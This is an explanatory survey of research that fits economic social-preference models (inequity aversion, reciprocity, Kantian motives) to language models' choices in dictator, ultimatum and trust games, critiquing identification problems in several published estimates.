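Suppose she believes that he will accept 30 percent with probability 0.5, 40 percent with probability 0.9 and an even split for certain. If she is selfish, the three offers are worth 0.35, 0.54 and 0.50 to her, so she offers 40 percent. With β = 0.3 and the same beliefs, they are worth 0.29, 0.49 and 0.50, so she offers half. But a selfish proposer also offers half if she thinks he will accept 40 percent with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, because the 40 percent offer is then worth only 0.48. This small change in her beliefs has the same effect on her offer as raising β from 0 to 0.3.

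The researcher can ask the model how likely it thinks each offer is to succeed, or state the probabilities in the prompt. In Abels and colleagues' games, a scripted partner follows a rule that the prompt describes, so the language model and the statistical model have the same information. They warn that otherwise, mistaken expectations about an unknown partner could look like preferences. They also note that estimating preferences and decision errors together doesn't guarantee that the data can separate them.

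### When every answer is the same

Language models often repeat their answers far more than people do. Cook and colleagues could not estimate parameters for Gemma 3, which offered nothing every time in their dictator game.

The likelihood has no maximum in such a case. Suppose a model gives nothing in all 100 answers. Any λ above zero puts some probability on other gifts, so a smaller λ always fits better and the estimate keeps shrinking towards zero. The researcher can still bound the ratio (1 − 2β)/λ. If the other gifts had a combined probability of more than 3 percent, a run of 100 zeros would occur less than 5 percent of the time. With the five options used above, the ratio is therefore probably at least 14. A selfish player with λ below about 0.07 meets this condition, as does a player with β = 0.4 and λ below about 0.014.

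The same thing can happen to a single parameter. In the earlier example, the model gave away more than half in only 4 of the 100 answers. About one bootstrap sample in sixty contains none of these four answers, so α has no finite estimate in that sample.

A researcher can get finite estimates even from identical answers by combining the likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values she considers plausible before seeing the data. Abels and colleagues use priors that favour consistent choices but allow for noise if there is evidence of it in the answers. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the prior wherever the data are uninformative. For example, 100 gifts of nothing are evidence that β is below 1/2, but whether the estimate is 0.1 or 0.4 depends mostly on the prior. The researcher can check how much the prior matters by refitting with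 a different one.

Varying the price helps here too. A player without noise gives nothing until m reaches 1/β − 1 and then gives until the payoffs are equal. If a model always gives nothing at m = 1 and always equalises the payoffs at m = 2, its β must be between 1/3 and 1/2, whatever λ is. Testing prices in between would narrow the range. Raising the temperature would make the answers vary, but Buchanan and Foster point out that this only rescales the utility differences and adds no information about the weights.

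An almost perfectly consistent model presents the opposite problem. If it gives nothing 99 times and gives away the whole pot once, that one answer can raise the estimate of λ considerably, because the logit assigns almost no probability to such a costly mistake when noise is low. Abels and colleagues allow for lapses, in which the model picks any option with equal probability. The lapse rate then accounts for the stray answer, and λ still describes the rest.

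### When answers cluster at nothing and at half

The logit model with linear inequity aversion can't produce the clusters near zero and near half that Cook and colleagues found. Below an even split, utility is a straight line, so the probabilities either rise or fall steadily towards half and can't be high at both ends and low in the middle.

Suppose a language model gives nothing 50 times and half 50 times. The best fit is β = 1/2, which describes a player who is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half. With the five options above, such a player would give nothing, a quarter and half equally often, so the fit predicts about 33 gifts of a quarter, but the language model made none.

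A mixture model assumes that the answers come from two or more types, each with its own parameters. If a share π of the answers comes from type 1, then

P(p) = π · P₁(p) + (1 − π) · P₂(p)

Here type 1 could have a β well below 1/2 and type 2 a β well above 1/2, and π would be 0.5. The log-likelihood rises from −109.9 with a single type to almost −69.3 with two. Each type still has the identification problem described above, so the researcher would need several prices to estimate the types' weights.

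Economists developed these models for groups of people. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) studied 85 people who took turns choosing whether to cooperate in groups of five. They fitted a mixture of free riders, unconditional altruists, people with Charness and Rabin's preferences, and people who cooperate to encourage those after them. Most participants were free riders, and about 30 percent were of the type that cooperates to encourage others. Many earlier studies had sorted people by a few answers, often just two, so one mistake could put someone in the wrong type. A mixture model estimates both the types and how often people make mistakes.

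A single language model's answers don't come from separate people who can be sorted into types, so a π of 0.5 means only that half of the answers look as if they came from a selfish player. The split may come from the prompts. Cook and colleagues used several wordings of the game, and some models gave much more under one wording than another. In that case the researcher should fit each wording separately, since a mixture would hide the cause. She should also keep answers at different prices apart, because a single player with β = 0.4 gives nothing at m = 1 and equalises at m = 3.

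A mixture is more convincing if both clusters appear under the same prompt and price. But adding types never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so the researcher should check whether the extra type also predicts answers she left out of the fit.

### Reading the probabilities directly

With some models, researchers can see the probabilities without collecting repeated answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. The usual rule for turning these scores into probabilities is

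P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / [sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j]

where uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the economists' logit formula. When the model answers with a single token, such as A or B, the random part of its choice therefore has the assumed form by construction. Whether the scores behave like a utility function is a separate question, which they tested on twelve models with choices between investment portfolios.

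For the seven models with public weights, they read the scores of A and B from a single run per question. They measured how the difference between the scores changed with the portfolios' return and risk. The ratio of the two effects gave the model's aversion to risk. This ratio removes the unknown scale that links utility to scores, just as dividing β/λ by 1/λ gives β in the dictator game. For the five models whose scores they could not generally read, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

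This would help with a dictator who always gives the same answer. A model that picks A in all 100 answers may give it a probability of 99.9 percent, and the remaining 0.1 percent is enough to compute a finite difference between the scores. But this doesn't solve the identification problem, because at m = 1 exact probabilities would give exact values of the same two quantities and still leave λ unknown.

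The scores also reflect things other than payoffs. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, most models put nearly all the probability on one of the labels. They corrected for this by asking every question twice, swapping the portfolios between the labels the second time. Suppose label A's score is 3 points higher than label B's in the original order and 1 point lower after the swap. Half the difference between these figures, (3 − (−1))/2 = 2, is the preference for the portfolio, and the remaining 1 point is the preference for the label.

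A more serious problem is that adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. The logit formula assumes that these odds stay the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. An estimate based on eleven possible gifts could therefore differ from one based on pairs of gifts, even if the model's answers to each kind of question were quite regular.

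The method also suits only some models and prompts. Buchanan and Foster used models that answer without reasoning first. If a model writes out its reasoning, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so the researcher would have to average over many samples of it.

### Testing the estimator before the experiment

A researcher can find most of these problems before sending a prompt to a model by running a parameter recovery test. She chooses values for α, β and λ, simulates answers from a player with those values, and fits the model to the simulated answers as if she didn't know the values. She repeats this many times and for many different values. If the estimates are centred on the true values and don't vary too much, the design can measure these parameters.

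Suppose a researcher simulates a player with α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and λ = 0.1 who answers 100 times at m = 1. Different starting values for the search would lead to different estimates with the same likelihood, which would reveal the identification problem. If the researcher adds 100 answers at m = 3, the standard errors would be about 0.02 for β and 0.015 for λ under the large-sample approximation. But this player so rarely gives enough to fall behind that more than four in five simulated data sets would contain no gift that large. The design would measure β well but usually give no finite estimate of α, so the researcher would need responder data to estimate α.

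She can also simulate answers that break her assumptions, such as answers from a mixture of selfish and equal-splitting types, and fit a single-type model to them. With the even mixture above, the estimates would describe an indifferent player who resembles neither type.

Anwar and colleagues ran simulations of this kind to help decide how many people to recruit. They found that 50 simulated participants were enough to recover their model's parameters.

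Buchanan and Foster tested their estimator on real language models with known preferences. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to choose portfolios according to a specified aversion to risk. One had a target of 0.0045, and the estimator returned 0.0046. The other had a target of 0.0001, close to indifference to risk, and the estimator returned 0.000087. Both estimates are good, but the training had taught both copies to follow the formula that the estimator assumes, and a model without that training may follow a different one.

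## Estimates from dictator and ultimatum games played in the model's own name

The earliest estimate comes from an experiment that varied the price of giving, the remedy described in the previous section. Most later researchers used ordinary dictator and ultimatum games, and some of their published numbers are misleading.

### GPT-3.5 and the price of giving

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran a series of 25 decisions 100 times with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in ChatGPT. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between itself and a randomly paired stranger. They told it to act as a human decision maker and to choose the solutions it liked most. They gave the same decisions to a representative sample of Americans.

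The researchers first checked whether any utility function could explain the choices. Suppose a player picks split A when B was available, and at other prices picks B when A would have left points to spare. No stable preference explains both choices. They scored each player's series of choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions and 0.9 means that the player's budgets would have to shrink by 10 percent to remove them. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 and people averaged 0.967.

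They then fitted the constant-elasticity function, in which a is the weight on the player's own payoff and a higher r means the player is more willing to accept unequal payoffs for a larger total. The last two columns of the table show what the estimates imply for a player with 100 points, each worth $1 if she keeps it.

| | a | r | Points given if worth $1 to the other | Points given if worth $3 to the other |
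|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.512 | 0.520 | 48 | 75 |
| People (pooled) | 0.735 | 0.330 | 18 | 27 |

GPT-3.5 split the points almost evenly when a point was worth the same to both players because it weighted the stranger's payoff nearly as heavily as its own. That split alone looks like a dislike of inequality, but when each point is worth $3 to the stranger, GPT-3.5 would keep $25 and let the stranger have $225. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse preferences would never give away more than 25 points, which leaves both with $75.

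This result depends on how the prompt stated the price. The original prompt said how much money one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead stated how many points one unit of money cost, the average consistency score fell to 0.698, and GPT-3.5 tended to buy more of whichever payoff had become more expensive. The score was 0.871 when they offered a list of eleven splits. People's scores fell less. Chen and colleagues chose not to estimate preferences from either set of answers, so a = 0.512 describes GPT-3.5 under one wording only. They suggest that the model defaults to a "50-50 split" when the format is unfamiliar because the phrase is so common in texts about dividing money.

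Later models also make consistent choices in this task. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found average scores between 0.968 and 0.999. Asking for all 25 decisions in a single reply, or offering a list of options, lowered the scores of the two small models, Llama and Qwen.

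### Early fits to the ultimatum game

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to ultimatum games. They started with nine models and kept the six that could usually work out both players' payoffs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and LLaMa 2 13B. Each model played both roles, with pots of up to $10 and offers in whole dollars, and answered 100 times per setting. There were probably ten settings, the number given in the appendix. A caption gives 56, but that is also the number of settings in the paper's gambling game.

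They reported that the models had a higher β and a lower α than people, using Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 values as the human benchmark. The result for α is easy to interpret. Ross and colleagues found the smallest share s that a model accepted more than half the time, and calculated

α = s/(1 − 2s)

This is the formula for the responder's cutoff, solved for α. A lower α therefore means that the models accepted smaller offers than the average person in the benchmark would.

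LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer, which makes its α so large that Ross and colleagues left it off their chart. But no value of α can explain rejecting an equal split, which gives the responder half the pot and leaves no inequality to dislike. Something other than envy must explain at least some of these rejections, and the model may not have treated the offers as money at all.

The result for β does not hold up. Ross and colleagues calculated it as one minus the average share that the model offered:

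| Model | Average offer | β by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| LLaMa 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |

The more a model offers, the less guilt the formula assigns it, and a proposer who offered nothing would get a β of 1. The formula applies to a choice that an ultimatum proposer does not face, between keeping a whole pot P while the other player gets nothing and both players getting s. If a player is indifferent between these two options, then P(1 − β) = s and her β is 1 − s/P.

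The offers alone don't determine β either, because they also depend on the probability the model assigns to rejection, which Ross and colleagues did not measure.

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) used nearly the same procedure with Google's small Gemma-7B model. They estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542, and concluded that the model shows less envy than people but more guilt. Their β seems to have the same problem, because 0.542 is what Ross and colleagues' formula gives for an average offer of 45.8 percent. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male and female names, the average offers were between 46 and 48 percent.

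Gemma-7B's estimated α of 0.454 doesn't fit its reported behavior of accepting any positive offer. A responder who accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, while one with an α of 0.454 would refuse any offer below 24 percent of the pot. Offers were in whole dollars, which may explain the higher figure. In a $4 pot, the smallest positive offer is a quarter of the money, so the formula gives an α of 0.5 for a responder who accepts every positive offer. That is only an upper limit, and Gemma-7B's α could be zero.

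Corazzini and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, but only with choices between gambles and sure payments. Those choices let them estimate its loss aversion but not its concern for others.

### The Federal Reserve estimates

Cook and colleagues went further than these studies by fitting a full random-utility model to dictator choices. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that other researchers could repeat their work. Most have 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but Meta's two Llama 4 models are much larger. Each model answered the dictator prompt about 120 times, with pots of different sizes.

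Cook and colleagues wanted to remove the fear of rejection without changing the rest of the ultimatum game, so they let the dictator keep everything if the recipient refuses. Their assumption that the model expects the recipient to accept matters because a dictator who expects him to refuse 10 percent also expects to lose nothing by offering it, so she may offer it without caring about him.

Some models may not have understood the rule. Gemma 3, which offered nothing every time, wrote that it was betting on the recipient to accept something over nothing, as if it would lose the pot if the recipient refused. But Gemma 3 made equal shares in a control task called the pie game, as did the seven other models that played. In that game the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take, so a selfish player should make them equal. We learn little from the control task about models that give half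 in any case.

The likelihood is the logit from the previous section. Cook and colleagues print the natural logarithms of their estimates and use α for aversion to being ahead and β for aversion to being behind, the reverse of the notation here. For Mistral v0.3, the printed α of 0.596 therefore becomes β = e^0.596 = 1.81. The first three numeric columns below show all their estimates converted this way.

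| Model | β (ahead) | α (behind) | λ | Possible β | Possible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 to 1 | 0 to 0.32 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 to 1 | 0 to 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 to 1 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 to 1 | 0 to 0.68 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.48 |
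| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 to 1 | 0 to 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | None | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 to 1 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0 to 0.46 | 0 to 5.3 |

Gemma 3 is missing from the table because its answers never varied. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model listed except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are.

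Taken literally, most of these estimates imply very strange preferences. Eight of the nine values of β are above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. A player with β = 1.81 who had $10 and could not share it would rather throw it all away than keep it while the other player had nothing.

### What the dictator estimates can tell us

The strange values probably result from the identification problem. Ordinary dictator gifts determine only the ratios (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, which for Mistral v0.3 are about 7.8 and 12.8. The values β = 0.89, α = 0.14 and λ = 0.10 give the same two ratios. Under the paper's printed equations, both sets of values predict that Mistral v0.3 gives half the pot with a probability of about 0.45, 40 percent of it with a probability of about 0.21, and 60 percent with a probability of about 0.13.

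Restricting one parameter, for example by fixing λ or capping β, could have solved this. But Cook and colleagues mention no restriction in the main text or appendix except the logarithms, which keep all three parameters positive. The problem doesn't show in the standard errors, where the error on β for Mistral v0.3 is only about 5 percent of the estimate. The nine values of λ are also suspiciously close, between 0.25 and 0.38, even though the models played quite differently. This could happen if every search started at the same point and stopped at the nearest good fit, but the paper doesn't give the starting values.

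Cook and colleagues also cite the small fitted λ as evidence that preferences explain most of the behavior. That argument holds only if the data can determine λ.

For any value of λ, β is above 1/2 for eight models and below 1/2 for Maverick. If we also assume that no model gains utility from being behind (α ≥ 0) or would throw away its own money to reduce its lead (β < 1), each pair of ratios allows only a limited range of values. The last two columns of the table show these ranges, ignoring sampling error.

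Seven of the models must then have a β of at least 0.70. The human average is 0.33 across all tasks and 0.39 in dictator experiments. There is therefore good evidence that these models dislike being ahead more than the average person does, at least for the prompts used in the fit, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The estimates do not support the same claim about being behind. Mistral v0.3's α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.32, a range that includes the human average of 0.27 in dictator experiments. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout would mind being behind less than the average person does. Cook and colleagues single out Maverick as the most envious model, but its α could be zero.

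No values of α and β fit OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, under these assumptions. By its own estimates, it gives 60 percent of the pot more than twice as often as 40 percent. Giving 40 percent is worth 0.6 − 0.2β to a dictator, which is more than 0.4 if β is below 1. Giving 60 percent is worth 0.4 − 0.2α, which is at most 0.4 if α isn't negative. An inequity-averse player would therefore give 40 percent of the pot more often than 60 percent. With β below 1, OLMo 2's choices require an α below −0.25, meaning it values the other player's payoff even when that player is ahead. Charness and Rabin's formula allows this, but Cook and colleagues' use of logarithms rules it out.

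### Which prompts and which humans

Cook and colleagues worded the dictator game in three ways, one of which asked the model to advise the dictator. They do not say which answers they used for the fit, but the fit can't have given the three wordings equal weight. A maximum-likelihood fit of this formula reproduces the average gift in its data, apart from rounding to tenths. The estimates for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average gift of 43 percent, but its actual average was about 23 percent across all three wordings. It was about 47 percent under the wording that described the game in the third person and told the model that it was Player A.

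The same third-person wording comes closest for Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi 4 Reasoning. But Maverick gave almost nothing under that wording, although its estimates imply an average gift of 21 percent. The table may therefore not describe the same situation for every model, which makes it risky to rank the models.

Cook and colleagues also seem to have matched the human estimates to their own parameters by letter rather than by meaning. They cite Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimates as ln(α) = −0.86 and ln(β) = −0.71, which convert to 0.42 and 0.49. Cook and colleagues use α for aversion to being ahead, but Nunnari and Pozzi use it for aversion to being behind, and the first version of their paper put that average at 0.43. The 0.49 is harder to trace, since it is well above the human average of about 0.33 for aversion to being ahead.

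Correcting the mix-up would not overturn the finding about β. The human benchmark for being ahead would fall from 0.42 to between 0.33 and 0.39, slightly further from the models' values. The models' α values remain too uncertain for a useful comparison with any human benchmark.

### Offers above half, to people and to machines

The responses reported in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) show how much a fitted utility function could miss. The paper did not estimate one, so its figures describe behavior, not preferences. Six models played the ultimatum game with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, giving up to 50 answers in each setting. The prompt specified whether the other player was a person or another AI model. In some settings the model decided for itself, and in others it advised a user.

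The first and last columns of numbers below are averages over all settings. The middle column covers only games the model played for itself.

| Model | Average offer | Change in offer if the responder is a person | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +10.7 points | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −7.5 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 32B version) | 33.1% | +20.0 points | 16.5% |
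| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −21.7 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +15.0 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +32.5 points | 36.3% |

Four of the six models offered more to a person than to another AI model. The difference was largest for Llama 3.2, while Llama 3.3 offered more to another AI model. Playing for itself, DeepSeek-R1 offered a person about half the money at every pot size, but its offers to another AI model fell from about 54 percent of a $10 pot to about 6 percent of a $10,000 pot.

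A utility function that includes only the two payoffs can't explain why a model makes different offers to people and machines, because the possible payoffs are the same with both. A researcher could estimate a separate β for each kind of responder, or keep a single β and assume the model expects people to reject more offers than machines do. She couldn't tell which is right from the offers alone.

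Offers above half raise the same question. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a proposer has no reason to offer 68 percent, because any responder would accept half and offering more leaves her with less than the responder. Araujo and Uhlig call such offers altruistic and suspect that they come from training models to be helpful and polite. However, the models' most common explanation was that a larger offer is safer. In one case Mistral, advising a user who faced an AI model, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. If these explanations are accurate, the large offers reflect excessive caution rather than kindness. Cook and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this. A slightly newer version of Mistral 7B gave just under half on average when a refusal could not reduce its payoff, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

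Low offers can also be mistakes. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people refuse any offer below 25 percent. Under that assumption, GPT-5 mini, the model closest to the selfish benchmark, lost about 60 percent of what it could have earned when it played for itself against people, so a selfish player with accurate beliefs would have offered more.

Converting the lowest acceptable shares into values of α would be misleading, because small differences in shares near half change α a lot. Mistral's average of 46.7 percent gives an α of about 7, while 45 percent would give 4.5 and 48 percent would give 12. Llama 3.2's average combines two quite different rules. It generally demanded at least half, but accepted very small amounts when it played for itself against another AI model.

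### The estimates side by side

The fitted models are all old by the field's standards. Ross and colleagues used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The newest model with fitted social preferences is Mistral Small 3.2, from June 2025, and Araujo and Uhlig's newest model is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. None of the numbers below are for a model released in 2026.

| Study | Models | Game | Utility function | Estimates | Human comparison |
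|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dictator choices at varying prices | Constant elasticity | a = 0.512, r = 0.520 | a = 0.735, r = 0.330 in the same task |
| Ross and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 | Ultimatum, both roles | Fehr–Schmidt | Reported β of 0.38 to 0.54, from a formula that falls as offers rise; α mostly below the human value | Assumed averages: α = 0.85, β = 0.32 |
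| Corazzini and colleagues | Gemma-7B | Ultimatum, both roles | Fehr–Schmidt | Reported α = 0.454, β = 0.542; accepting every positive offer implies α of at most 0.125 | α of 0.6 to 1.0 and β of 0.2 to 0.3, as cited in the study |
| Cook and colleagues | Nine open-weight models; no estimate for Gemma 3 | Dictator, with a refusal that leaves the pot with the dictator | Fehr–Schmidt with logit noise | β above 1/2 for eight models and below 1/2 for Llama 4 Maverick; α not determined | Dictator experiments: α = 0.27, β = 0.39 |
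| Araujo and Uhlig | Six models, including GPT-5 mini | Ultimatum, both roles | None (behavior only) | Average offers of 7.5% to 67.9% | Average offers of about 40% |

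## Reciprocity and beliefs in the trust game

The utility functions fitted to language models so far leave out reciprocity, the tendency to repay kindness and unkindness. The trust game seems well suited to measuring it, because the second mover decides how much to return after the first mover has sent him money. But he may return money for other reasons, and the first mover's transfer depends on what she expects him to do.

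### Why a generous return does not show reciprocity

In the trust game where each player starts with $10 and transfers are tripled, a second mover with β above 1/2 returns twice what the first mover sent only because he dislikes being ahead. Plain altruism can also make returns rise with the transfer. A second mover with the constant-elasticity function (a = 0.8 and r near 0) returns $1 after a transfer of $5 and $8 after a transfer of $10.

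Suppose that kindness raises the weight he puts on her payoff by γ. Every transfer in the trust game at least appears kind, so his returns depend only on β + γ. Whatever she sends, a player with β = 0.6 and γ = 0 returns as much as one with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2.

The researcher can tell these players apart by offering the same final payoffs without the kind act. She gives the player $25 and a stranger $5, and lets the player give the stranger any amount. The player with β = 0.6 again gives $10, but the player with β = 0.4 gives nothing, because nobody has done him a favour.

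### A utility function with γ and δ

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated concern for the distribution of money and reciprocity together. Their utility function extends Charness and Rabin's weighted average of the two payoffs to both kinds of reciprocity:

U = (1 − w)x + w · y

The weight w starts at β if the player is ahead and at −α if the player is behind. It changes by γ if the other player has acted kindly and by δ if the other player has acted unkindly. A positive γ means that the player rewards kindness, and a negative δ means that the player punishes unkindness. (The paper uses α for the weight itself, so its α has the opposite sign.)

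Bruhin and colleagues gave 174 students in Zurich 39 dictator choices between two allocations, X and Y, at many prices of helping. The students faced the same choices again after a kind move and after an unkind one. In both cases, the other player could have imposed a third allocation, Z, but let the student choose between X and Y instead. The move was kind if Z was worse for the student than either X or Y and the other player risked losing money by passing it up. It was unkind if Z was better for the student than either X or Y and the other player hoped to gain by passing it up. When asked to rate such moves, the students did see them as kind and unkind.

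Suppose a student with w = 0.46 can take 900 and leave the other player 300, or take 800 and leave him 400. The first option is worth 0.54 × 900 + 0.46 × 300 = 624 to her and the second 616, so she keeps the extra 100. Now suppose he could have imposed 600 for her and 500 for himself, but let her choose. If γ = 0.15, her weight on his payoff rises to 0.61 and the two options are worth 534 and 556, so she gives up the 100. She switches at a weight of 0.5, so these two choices show only that γ is above 0.04. Choices with different trade-offs between the two payoffs narrow it down.

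These weights are for the most generous of the three types that Bruhin and colleagues found with a mixture model. Bruhin and colleagues report willingness to pay, which is w/(1 − w) dollars for each dollar the other player gains. The table converts this to weights.

| Type | Share of students | Pays to give $1 when ahead | Pays to give $1 when behind | β | α | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
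| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents | 0.46 | −0.16 | γ about 0.15, smaller δ |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents | 0.13 | −0.07 | No γ, small δ |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Nothing | Pays 78 cents to take $1 away | About 0 | Probably 0.44 | Neither clearly present |

After a kind act, the strong altruists would pay $1.59 when ahead and 45 cents when behind. Both figures imply a γ of about 0.15, as they should if kindness shifts the weight equally in both situations.

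The 78 cents is probably a slip. Under the formula, a player who would pay that much to take $1 away has an α of about 3.5, which is outside the range that the experiment could measure. Dividing 0.44 by 1 − 0.44 gives 0.78, but the formula requires dividing by 1 + 0.44, which gives a willingness to pay of about 30 cents.

Reciprocity matters less than the distribution of money for the average student, who would pay 33 cents to give a poorer player $1 and at most 50 cents if that player had been kind. These amounts imply an average γ of at most about 0.08. The average γ also fell significantly over the three months between the two sessions, while α, β and δ hardly changed, so a single measurement of γ calls for some caution even in people.

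The same students also played ten trust games. If the first mover trusted, the second mover could keep 1,200 and leave her nothing, or give her 900 and keep 1,200 minus a cost of between 0 and 900. By the formula, a strong altruist with γ = 0 would give her 900 up to a cost of about 600, and one with γ = 0.15 would do so at every cost. The strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy. But students who were averse to being behind often repaid trust at low and medium costs, although their estimates implied that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that this type's preferences are unstable, and that the utility function may leave out something that matters when a player has received trust.

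### The first mover's beliefs

Suppose that both players get 30 if the first mover does not trust. If she trusts, the second mover chooses between an even split of 50 each and a split that gives him 80 and her 20. Let q be the probability she assigns to his choosing the even split. If she is selfish, she trusts when 50q + 20(1 − q) is more than 30, which is true when q is above 1/3.

| First mover | Trusts if q is above |
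|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.33 |
| Averse to being behind (α = 0.2) | 0.52 |
| Altruistic even when behind (α = −0.2) | 0 (always trusts) |

The altruist trusts even if she is sure he will keep the money, because 20 for her and 80 for him is worth 32 to her. So the same transfer could come from a selfish person who expects him to return enough or from an altruist who expects him to keep everything.

As with ultimatum offers, a researcher can separate the two by asking for q or stating it. She can also estimate it from other answers. The second mover's beliefs can matter as well. He may return money because he thinks she is counting on it, a motive called guilt aversion that Fehr and Charness review alongside reciprocity. (Some economists also call β guilt, but β does not depend on what anyone expects.)

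### GPT-4o's stated beliefs and fitted preferences

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, asked GPT-4o for its moves and its beliefs about the other player in 18 games, and collected 50 answers to each. Six were trust games, including the one above, six were ultimatum games, and six were sequential prisoner's dilemmas. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that move before choosing between the same two options. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player earns the most by defecting against someone who cooperates.

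Like Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, they add a moral motive, which they call Kantian, to Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A player with Kantian weight κ puts weight 1 − κ on the payoff she expects and κ on the payoff she would get if the other player used the same strategy as she does. In the trust game above, if everyone trusts and splits the money, everyone gets 50. If everyone trusts and keeps the money, a player gets 80 in one role and 20 in the other, which also averages 50. The moral motive therefore gives her no reason to split the money in this game, though it would if the even split paid 60 each.

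| | GPT-4o | 112 human participants |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| κ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| λ (in points) | 1.77 | 7.19 |

GPT-4o split the money in 95 percent of its answers as second mover in the trust games, compared with 33 percent for people. It also reacted much less to payoffs. Across the six prisoner's dilemmas, the share of people who reciprocated cooperation ranged from 15 to 50 percent and was highest where they gave up the least by doing so. GPT-4o's share stayed between 90 and 100 percent. It did react to payoffs in the ultimatum game, where it accepted 20 points out of 100 in 96 percent of its answers but 15 points in only 54 percent.

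GPT-4o's beliefs about others did not match its own behavior. It repaid cooperation 98 percent of the time but predicted that others would do so only 67 percent of the time. People repaid cooperation 31 percent of the time and predicted a rate of 28 percent.

In the trust game above, GPT-4o trusted in 94 percent of its answers, and on average it put the probability of the even split at 60 percent. With that belief, trusting earns 38 points on average, against 30 for not trusting, so a selfish player would trust too. The same is true in all six trust games.

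The evidence for a high β comes mainly from GPT-4o's choices as second mover, after the other player has been kind. In one prisoner's dilemma, it could repay cooperation for 45 points each, or defect and get 90 while the other player got 10. A player without noise repays cooperation only if 45 is more than 90 − 80w, which requires a w above 0.56. GPT-4o repaid cooperation in 90 percent of its answers. But a β of about 0.3 is enough to explain its usual choices as first mover in all 18 games, given its average stated beliefs and leaving κ aside. Since the formula has no γ, the estimate of 0.61 could combine a β of 0.3 with a γ of 0.3.

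Lu and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as the model's true preferences, because its answers varied so little. They treat the parameters as a summary of its behavior under the assumed formula. This summary does not extend to other models. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games, except when they accepted offers as ultimatum responders.

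### Training a model to have chosen preferences

Lu and colleagues also tried to change GPT-4o's preferences. When they described the desired preferences in the prompt, cooperation stayed high. They then fine-tuned the model on 400 worked solutions to sequential prisoner's dilemmas. One copy learned from the choices of a selfish player, and another from those of a player with κ = 0.5 and no aversion to inequality.

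| | Selfish copy: target | Selfish copy: estimate | Moral copy: target | Moral copy: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| β | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| κ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

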